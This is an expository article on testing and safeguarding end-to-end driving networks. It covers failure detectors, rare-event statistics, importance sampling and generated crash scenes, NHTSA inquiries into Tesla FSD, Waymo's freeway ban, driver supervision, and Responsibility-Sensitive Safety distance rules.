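Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. Fail2Drive includes a mailbox standing on the line between two lanes, clear of the car's path. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely to avoid it, which was more dangerous than the mailbox. Models can also fail in familiar scenes. SimLingo fails on about a third of Bench2Drive's routes, even though all of them are in towns it has trained on. An alarm that measured only unfamiliarity could miss many of these failures.

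*SRP* (2026) instead trains a detector to predict failure directly. It records the internal activity of UniAD, VAD and a third network, DriveTransformer, as they drive in Bench2Drive, and labels the two seconds before each collision, traffic-rule violation or departure from the route. The detector learns which activity tends to come before a failure. It can catch danger in ordinary-looking scenes, but like SafeDAgger's monitor, it has little information to use if the driving network doesn't respond to an obstacle. It also learns from past failures, and Zhong and colleagues warn that learned risk estimates may become unreliable in new dangerous situations.

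*SRP*'s main results use thresholds chosen on the test routes, which makes the results look better than they would in use. It allows false alarms on up to 5 per cent of frames, which at 20 frames a second is up to 3,600 an hour, although many would come in clusters. A driver would soon ignore such an alarm, but it might be acceptable if a program used it only to make the car a little more cautious.

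A detector can also look for contradictions between sensors. *AutoAgent0* compares what the camera and the laser scanner detect, and checks the planned path against the combined result. This can catch an obstacle that the driving network ignores, even if the scene looks ordinary. It won't help if neither sensor's software recognises the obstacle.

A car that detects unfamiliar conditions could also adjust its network while driving, without labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this under heavy artificial camera noise. Adaptation raised the driving scores of all five networks tested on ten Bench2Drive routes. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the best one. On recorded scenes, adaptation sometimes made the predicted paths worse. The researchers have not yet worked out when the car should start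 and stop adapting.

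## Can rare failures be found before they cause harm?

A dangerous fault may appear only once in millions of miles on ordinary roads, but Fail2Drive can expose a network's failures on a hundred short routes because its designers put something unusual on each one.

### Counting miles

The most direct test is to drive and count the failures. If a car causes a death with probability $F$ in each mile, the chance that it covers $n$ miles without causing one is $(1-F)^n$, or about $e^{-Fn}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $Fn = \ln 20$, or about 3. After $n$ miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate per mile is therefore about $3/n$.

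*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to show that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is safer than human drivers would take much longer. If its death rate were 20 per cent lower, it would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving the difference. Injuries are about 70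 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than the human one.

A record of miles driven without a death applies directly only to the software version that drove them. Suppose a developer replaces the network every 10 million miles, and no version ever causes a death. The latest version's own record then supports an upper limit no lower than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Earlier versions' miles still provide some evidence, since successive versions are usually similar. But retraining an end-to-end network can change every weight in it, and engineers can't tell from the code which behaviours have stayed the same.

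### Why imitation neglects rare events

Behaviour cloning minimises average error, which rare events hardly affect. Suppose a network controls the brakes on a scale from 0 to 1, and its typical error is 0.02. In one frame out of 100,000, a pedestrian has stepped into the road and the human driver brakes fully, but the network doesn't brake at all. These failures add only 0.00001 to the average error.

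| Type of frame | Share of frames | Squared error | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,999 in 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00040 |
| Pedestrian in the road | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The total loss is 0.00041, which looks excellent. Teaching the network to brake for the pedestrian would lower it by 0.00001. Reducing the typical error on ordinary frames from 0.02 to 0.0197 would lower it slightly more.

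If one frame in 100,000 comes from an emergency in which the car should brake, and each emergency lasts one second at ten frames a second, the car meets one about every 28 hours. A collection of 1,800 hours, like the one KE:SAI used, would contain about 65. But if the training program adjusts the network's weights after each random batch of 256 frames, only about one batch in 390 includes a frame from an emergency.

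Real recordings may contain even fewer examples of full braking, because a good driver notices the pedestrian early and slows down before it is necessary. Drivers also almost never crash, so ChauffeurNet's developers trained it on made-up collisions.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse how rarity affects training. Suppose only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are useful, while the others push the weights in random directions that cancel out on average. If the strength of the push doesn't depend on whether an example is useful, the variance of each weight adjustment is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if the program ignored the useless examples. When one example in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times greater. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, but events that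 are ten times as rare give ten times the variance.

These assumptions suit their own research, which trains simulated traffic to cause crashes, better than they suit a driving network, which learns most of its skills from ordinary examples. Ignoring ordinary examples also doesn't create more rare ones. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng add that crashes alone would not be enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses.

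### The case for training in stages

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) argues that dividing a driving system into stages can greatly reduce the number of training examples it needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

They begin with testing, where a developer needs at least about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ examples to tell whether a system fails with probability $\varepsilon$ or $2\varepsilon$. With far fewer, there would probably be no failures to count in either case. They expect training to need several orders of magnitude more examples.

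In a system with stages, some accidents require several things to go wrong at once. For example, the car may hit another vehicle only if the detector misses that vehicle and the vehicle is also in a dangerous position. If detection is no worse for vehicles in dangerous positions than for others, the probability of both is at most the product of the two separate probabilities. For $T$ such events $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the bound is

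$$P(\text{failure}) \le c^{T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where $c$ limits how much more likely each event becomes when the earlier ones have happened. With three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and $c = 1.1$, the limit is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. A few million examples would be enough to check each probability, whereas no one could collect the $10^{18}$ or so needed to observe the combined failure directly.

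The result depends on $c$ being small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua plausibly argue that it is, because nearby vehicles are easier to detect and unusual ones are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. But failures can share a cause. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million cases. If the radar also misses a tenth of the vehicles that the camera misses, for example in heavy spray, both fail once in 10,000 cases. That is 100 times as often, so $c$ is 100.

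Driving can also create the connection between missed detections and danger. If the detector misses a stopped lorry at 100 metres, the car doesn't slow down and is soon dangerously close to it.

Checking $c$ from data alone removes the saving in examples. To show that the radar misses no more than one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the camera misses, a developer needs about 3,000 camera misses in which the radar detected every vehicle. Collecting these takes about 3 million examples, the same number needed to show directly that both sensors fail together no more than once in a million cases. The assumption about $c$ therefore has to come from knowledge of how the sensors work, such as the different physics of cameras and radar.

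The bound for the whole system also has a leftover term, the probability of an accident when every stage has worked as intended. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this probability is close to zero and give a tyre explosion as an example of such an accident. In a real system, the term would also include accidents in any situation that the designers did not assign to a stage.

### Replies to the argument

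Later theory suggests that labeling intermediate steps reduces the number of training examples needed, but not exponentially. This theory covers programs that reach an answer through a chain of $T$ steps, as language models do. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$ if the training data show every step, and grows at most in proportion to $T$ if they show only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that some tasks require this growth. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the final answer needs no examples, although the individual steps are hard to learn. None of these results is about driving, but they suggest that the exponential saving comes from the assumption of independent failures, not from the stages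 themselves.

Many end-to-end networks, including UniAD, now learn stages such as detection as auxiliary tasks. Engineers can then measure detection failures separately, but the planner may still respond badly to a vehicle the network has detected.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, found that DiffusionDrive, another camera-based network, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions. They tested it in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages near-collisions in scenes rebuilt from real recordings. Their standard for detection was fairly loose, since the network had to find the vehicle only half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Still, even perfect detection would not have prevented most of the collisions in these tests.

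Another reply is that a network can learn about rare situations from other sources. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and they see promise in models pretrained on images and text. More driving data also helps, although Xu and colleagues warn of rapidly diminishing returns from adding ordinary scenes. Pretraining and extra data may reduce the number of driving examples needed for training, but they don't change the $3/n$ rule, so a developer who tests only the finished car still has to drive just as far.

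### Collecting unusual scenes

Searching existing recordings can provide more examples of rare events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 clips of unusual driving situations, each 20 seconds long. The situations include animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people in uniform directing traffic.

In a trial of the search method on 6.4 million miles of recordings, software picked out 6,888 miles and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of them, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 recorded. These scenes are rarer than those in most datasets but far more common than fatal accidents, since Americans drive about 92 million miles for each death. The search relied largely on labels from Waymo's perception software, so it may have missed objects that the software didn't recognise. A language model and manual selection added some scenes that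 the search rules didn't cover.

For each test clip, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A network whose path stays close enough to a rated path receives that path's score. If it strays further, its score drops, but never below 4. This is fairer than measuring the distance to a single human path, because swerving and braking may both be acceptable. But a path far from all three gets 4 whether it is harmless or leads into a wall. The test is also open-loop. The raters chose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to respond, so the car's past motion, which the network receives, may partly reveal how it responded.

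Xu, Lin and colleagues conclude that training on extra datasets clearly helps networks built on language models but gives diffusion-based networks only minor gains. The published scores are weak evidence for this. Poutine, a language-model system trained with one extra dataset, scored 7.99, but HMVLM, trained only on Waymo's clips, scored 7.74, higher than the 7.56 for AutoVLA, which used two extra datasets. These systems also differed in how they used reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

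Developers can also look for rare scenes while people are driving. In *shadow mode*, which Liu and Feng attribute to Tesla, the driving software runs without controlling the car, and a computer flags moments when the software's output differs from the driver's actions. Liu and Feng found no published details of how well this works.

### Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, a program can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with planning software for a commercial driverless truck. The software was a modular planner, not an end-to-end network. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while errors were added to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

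With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows only that it crashes in fewer than about 0.15 per cent of such runs. The researchers then tried two search methods. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program chooses the errors and is rewarded for causing a crash, with a higher reward when the errors are more likely. In the other method, a diffusion model generates patterns of errors and repeatedly retrains on those that bring the vehicles closest together.

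| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

The program had learned to choose errors that cause crashes, so the 94.6 per cent is not the truck's crash rate. Most of these crashes followed a similar pattern. The diffusion model caused only nine crashes, but the errors it used were more likely and more varied. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The researchers assumed a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring one, so the results don't show how often a real truck would face these error patterns.

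Finding a crash and estimating how often crashes happen are different tasks. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only some of the possible failures. For the second task, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that a measure of safety, such as the time left before a collision, falls below a threshold in normal traffic. It argues that proving a car "correct" isn't feasible because people disagree about what counts as correct driving. For example, a car might have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry.

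*Subset simulation* estimates such a probability in steps. A program runs many simulated drives and keeps the most dangerous tenth, then generates variations of those drives and repeats the selection. An event at the end of six steps has a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 1,000 drives per step, this takes about 6,000 drives instead of millions. Unlike Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound, it doesn't assume independence, because each step measures how often drives at one level of danger reach the next. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods, practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but named the large number of variables in a driving scene as a key limitation.

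### Making traffic more dangerous

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. If a program draws $n$ simulated drives $x_i$ from a dangerous version of traffic, $q$, it estimates the crash rate in normal traffic, $p$, as

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $C(x_i)$ is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a certain sudden cut-in happens in one normal drive out of a million, and the program makes it happen in one out of 100. Each resulting crash then counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. If 10,000 drives include 100 of these cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is $20 \times 10^{-4}/10^4$, or two crashes in 10 million drives. In normal traffic, the program would need 5 million drives on average to see just one.

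The difficulty is choosing which of the simulated cars around the test car should do something dangerous, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make these choices. The surrounding cars mostly behave like recorded human drivers, but at moments the network selects, one may cut in or brake hard.

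Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in a preliminary experiment because too few moments were relevant to a crash. To solve this, the researchers used *dense reinforcement learning*, which removes the moments without danger and joins the rest, so the final reward affects only choices that could matter. In that experiment, it removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

Estimating a simulated car's crash rate on 400 metres of two-lane motorway to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives in normal traffic. It took about 91,000 in the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. To check the result, the researchers also ran about 234 million drives in normal traffic. The two crash rates agreed after the correction, as did the types of crash, which is strong evidence that the method works within the simulator.

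They then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks with virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in normal traffic. Nobody could run that many drives with a real car, so this result has no independent check. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the tests are also better evidence of how the car reacts to traffic than of whether its sensors would detect real vehicles.

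Importance sampling is harder to apply to a network that drives from images. Liu and Feng note in a preprint that the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A few nearby cars can be described by their positions and speeds, but even a small image has about 50,000 pixels. Correcting the estimates requires knowing how likely each scene is in normal driving.

### Generating dangerous scenes for training

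Several research teams in 2026 used generated scenes to retrain networks. Seyam and colleagues designed theirs around the weaknesses of a particular planner:

1. They copied the planner's final layers and trained a small network to feed them the true positions of roads and vehicles, which avoided rendering video during the search.
2. A program adjusted the steering and acceleration of another vehicle to bring it into conflict with the planner's path.
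3. A second program calculated an escape path. It discarded the scene if the car couldn't stay at least 4 metres clear after a reaction time of one second, which eliminated 15 per cent of the attacks.
4. A video generator rendered 50 of the remaining scenes, and the original planner trained on them together with ordinary driving.

After each planner trained on scenes designed for it, SparseDrive's collision rate in the NeuroNCAP simulator fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. NeuroNCAP uses a different rendering method from the training scenes, so the improvement was not just the result of training on similar images. But when DiffusionDrive trained on scenes designed for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for its own scenes. A developer might therefore need a new set of scenes after each major change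 to a network.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) also reports that retraining cut SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. The rate before retraining was almost twice the one Seyam and colleagues measured for the same planner, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Retraining with the new scenes improved UniAD substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop tests.

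The other evidence is weaker. *RiskStage* (2026) reports that training three networks on generated scenes generally reduced their collisions on scenes from two other generators. The tests used only 83 and 31 original scenes and checked for collisions over three seconds. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes further training a network in a simulator that had learned to generate driving scenes. The network had fewer collisions afterwards, but the test scenes came from the same simulator.

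### What the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling can correct for events that are too common in a simulator, but not for events that never occur there. The estimate is accurate only if $q$, the probability of simulating a drive, is above zero for every drive that could end in a crash, and $p$, the drive's probability in the model of normal traffic, matches real traffic. If sudden cut-ins are five times as common as that model assumes, the estimate of the crashes they cause will be a fifth of the true value, however many drives the program runs.

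Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes driving situations in six layers, but their method varies only two of them, moving objects and the shape of the road. It doesn't cover weather, roadworks or road signs. They suggest adding other layers using large real-world datasets, but these also contain few examples of the rarest conditions.

Video generators are similarly limited by their training data. The one Seyam and colleagues used was trained only on nuScenes, whose scenes come from the United States and Singapore. It can show a familiar car heading straight for the camera, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a realistic overturned lorry or flooded road. If a generated lorry looks wrong, a network may learn to brake for the flaws in the picture, much as ALVINN learned to steer by the smears in its shifted images.

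## What has happened on public roads, and what guards against the network's mistakes?

Public roads contain many of the rare conditions that simulators leave out, but records of driving on them rarely show what the network did on its own. Companies add safeguards, such as a supervising driver or a program that checks the planned path, so a crash or a safe journey results from the network and its safeguards together.

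### How end-to-end are today's cars?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has been close to the narrow kind of end-to-end system since version 12, which reached customers in early 2024. Tesla's release notes described a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes FSD as relying only on cameras and projecting a path for the car. Neither source explains what checks Tesla applies to that path.

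Tesla classes FSD as Level 2 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. At Level 2 the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it constantly and is responsible for the driving.

The openpilot system from comma.ai is also Level 2, and its published model can be examined part by part. Gao and colleagues list an image network with 352.9 million parameters, a planning network with 16.2 million that outputs a path, and further outputs with 12.5 million. One of these further outputs estimates the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, which openpilot's adaptive cruise control uses to keep its distance. The path is therefore planned end-to-end, but a conventional controller can limit the speed.

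Wayve combines one learned model with a safety sub-system that it has not explained. NVIDIA's driving software for Mercedes-Benz pairs an end-to-end network with a separate conventional safety system. NVIDIA also announced Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models, in January 2026, but presented the models mainly as teachers for smaller networks, not as software to run in a car.

Waymo's design combines a network with a validation layer, so its record on public roads reflects both, and how much the network contributed is unknown.

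### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million Teslas over reports that FSD was breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. They fall mainly into three groups, and some reports belong to more than one:

| Alleged behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
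|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandling a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane, or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

All six company reports in the first row describe a Tesla that entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured people. In at least some cases the car had apparently stopped completely before driving on, so failing to notice the junction can't explain all six crashes.

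Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but that doesn't show whether FSD handles similar junctions elsewhere.

The 58 reports aren't enough to calculate a rate of violations. Drivers don't report every red light their car runs, and people who file complaints may be mistaken about what the software did. A rate would also require the distance driven with FSD on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and 4 media reports.

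Tesla's answers took longer than planned. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand in January, at about 300 a day. After that, it expected to analyse only ten relevant incidents a week, so 80 incidents would take eight weeks. NHTSA granted further partial extensions on 4 March and 20 March, and was still collecting evidence at the later date. Tesla can update FSD in the meantime, so any finding may apply to a version of the network that few cars still run.

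### Glare, fog and dust

A separate NHTSA inquiry, which is further along, concerns the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver, a practical version of the alarms for unfamiliar scenes. NHTSA identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

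Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is one step short of seeking a recall. Its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that FSD was struggling or that they had to intervene. In August the agency gave Tesla more time for some of its answers, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

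### Is FSD ten times safer than a human?

Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had checked such claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they draw on a Reuters investigation and describe four faults in the comparison.

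Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away. The federal figures therefore include many milder crashes. If two hypothetical fleets each had 200 airbag crashes and 600 towing crashes over the same distance, counting only airbag crashes for one and only towing crashes for the other would make the first look three times as safe.

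Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features. Part of the difference may therefore come from automatic emergency braking or the age of the car rather than FSD.

The third fault is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, NHTSA's order covers the crash but Tesla's statistic leaves it out. Finally, Tesla depends on data that the car transmits automatically. A severe crash can destroy the transmitter, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the data.

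These objections are strong reasons to reject the tenfold figure, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, because correcting the comparison would require data that Tesla has not published. The senators asked for answers by 6 July.

Tesla similarly told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. Those figures were based on American data and on the assumption that Teslas using FSD had replaced every vehicle on the road.

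### Waymo's injuries and its freeway ban

Waymo has better evidence. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is enough to give a fairly precise rate for injuries but not for deaths, which are too rare.

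Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. People who drive the same city streets at the same hours are a fairer comparison than the national average. But the reduction is so large that a modest error in the comparison would not eliminate it.

An average over all roads can still hide a fault on one kind of road. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety.

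It had restricted Waymo once before, after similar incidents on 18 May, and the problem returned despite the company's corrective steps. Waymo said the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, Fortune reported. If so, they don't add to an injury rate, even though people were working in the closed lanes.

The order applied only to California, and Waymo extended the pause to its other markets on its own. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California ban stays in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

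### Who was driving in Texas?

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, that ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and crashed into a house. A 76-year-old woman inside died.

The driver told police he had passed out while using Tesla's driver assistance, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Within days, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave a different account, saying that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that it was still down after the crash, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

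In July, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, published preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). They support Elluswamy's account of the pedal. FSD was engaged, and the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. Investigators also found searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" on the driver's phone. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and the woman's family sued him and Tesla.

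The Next Web concluded that the finding clears FSD in this crash, while Fortune (2026) wrote only that it suggests the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and says all aspects remain under investigation.

The pedal data is good evidence that FSD did not choose the speed. It doesn't show whether the driver pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or while unconscious. It also doesn't settle whether the car should have noticed that he was unfit to drive, or whether it should accept full throttle towards the end of a residential street. Both the driver's actions and the car's design may therefore have contributed to the crash, but a crash database records only a death with FSD engaged.

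Other cases seem to implicate the software, but less information about them is public. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data shows driver assistance was on. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths using federal records with key details blacked out. "Autopilot or FSD" covers two different products, so such a record may not identify which software was driving.

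### A human supervisor

A human supervisor has to notice that the car is about to do something wrong, decide to act, and take control in time. This works well for faults that develop slowly and visibly. For example, a driver who is watching the road can easily correct a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane over five seconds.

Sudden actions leave the driver much less time to respond. Suppose FSD moves into an oncoming lane when another car is 100 metres away. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, they will meet in 2.5 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening and grip the wheel has one second left to steer back. NHTSA found that some lane changes of this kind apparently gave drivers little notice or opportunity to intervene. Its inquiry focuses on whether FSD's unexpected actions prevent drivers from supervising it.

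Drivers also have little reason to watch a system that rarely fails. As an invented example, suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches nine out of ten, so one goes uncorrected every 10,000 hours. If a better network makes a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 hours, but its driver has relaxed and catches one in ten, one goes uncorrected about every 11,000 hours. The tenfold improvement in the network has hardly made the car safer.

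Car makers can design cars to check that the driver is watching. Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles in 2023 to improve how Autopilot, its older system, does this. But in August 2025, Tesla said a coming FSD update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, questioned the company about this and a similar statement because a Level 2 system depends on the driver's full attention.

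A supervisor also needs to know when the system is failing. A driver can do almost nothing if FSD gives an alert immediately before impact. In the poor-visibility crashes, even a driver who was watching might have assumed that FSD could detect the vehicle ahead.

### A program that checks the path

A rule-based check runs on every planned path and doesn't get tired. Gao and colleagues used one with their version of openpilot. Ten times a second, it keeps the shape of the network's path but sets a target speed of its own:

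$$v^* = \min(v_{\text{set}},\, v_{\text{curve}},\, v_{\text{lead}})$$

Here $v_{\text{set}}$ comes from the car's speed when the software took over and the speed in the network's plan, and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the highest speed that openpilot's controller allows behind the vehicle ahead. The speed limit for bends is $v_{\text{curve}} = \sqrt{a_{\text{lat}}/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path and $a_{\text{lat}}$ is the maximum sideways acceleration allowed. If $a_{\text{lat}}$ is 2 metres per second squared and the bend has a radius of 50 metres, the limit is 10 metres per second, even if the network planned to go faster.

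Front collisions in simulation rose about fivefold when Gao and colleagues removed the limit $v_{\text{lead}}$. Cases of leaving the road or the route rose only from 16 to 19. This is direct evidence that a simple rule can prevent many of a network's mistakes, but only the kind it covers.

The rule also gets the position and speed of the vehicle ahead from the same network that plans the path, which matters more on a real road. If the network doesn't detect a stopped lorry, $v_{\text{lead}}$ imposes no limit and the car drives on. A check can catch a bad decision about a detected object, but it needs separate information to catch a missed one, for example from radar or a laser scanner with its own software.

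NHTSA is looking into this question at Tesla, which began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone. Tesla supplied the agency with documents that included one titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has demanded the tests and messages behind it. Until those are public, the title is suggestive, but it is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

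When a check rejects a path, the car needs a replacement. Usually it slows down, but that works only if there is room to stop. Otherwise the replacement may also need to steer, which makes it a second driving system with its own faults.

Waymo's cars have a validation layer, but three of them entered the closure on Route 101. It isn't clear from the public accounts which part failed. The perception software may have missed the closure, or the layer may have had no rule that applied to it.

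### How much distance is safe?

Any rule about following distance needs a number. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who had argued for training driving systems in stages, proposed one with Shaked Shammah in 2017. They called their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

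where $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The formula follows from a worst case:

1. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, and stops after $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$.
2. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond. Until then it may even be accelerating at $a$, so it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
3. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder and stops after at most $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$.
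4. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The response time is half a second, and $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car needs $10.25 + 44.1$ metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is about 29 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, the safe gap doubles to about 59 metres.

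If the car starts with a safe gap and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, it can't run into the vehicle ahead. This guarantee is proved without crash statistics, but it holds only while its assumptions do. They fail, for example, when the car ahead hits a fallen tree and decelerates faster than $b_{\max}$. Choosing a cautious value for every quantity would cover more such cases, but the gap would be so large that other drivers would keep cutting into it.

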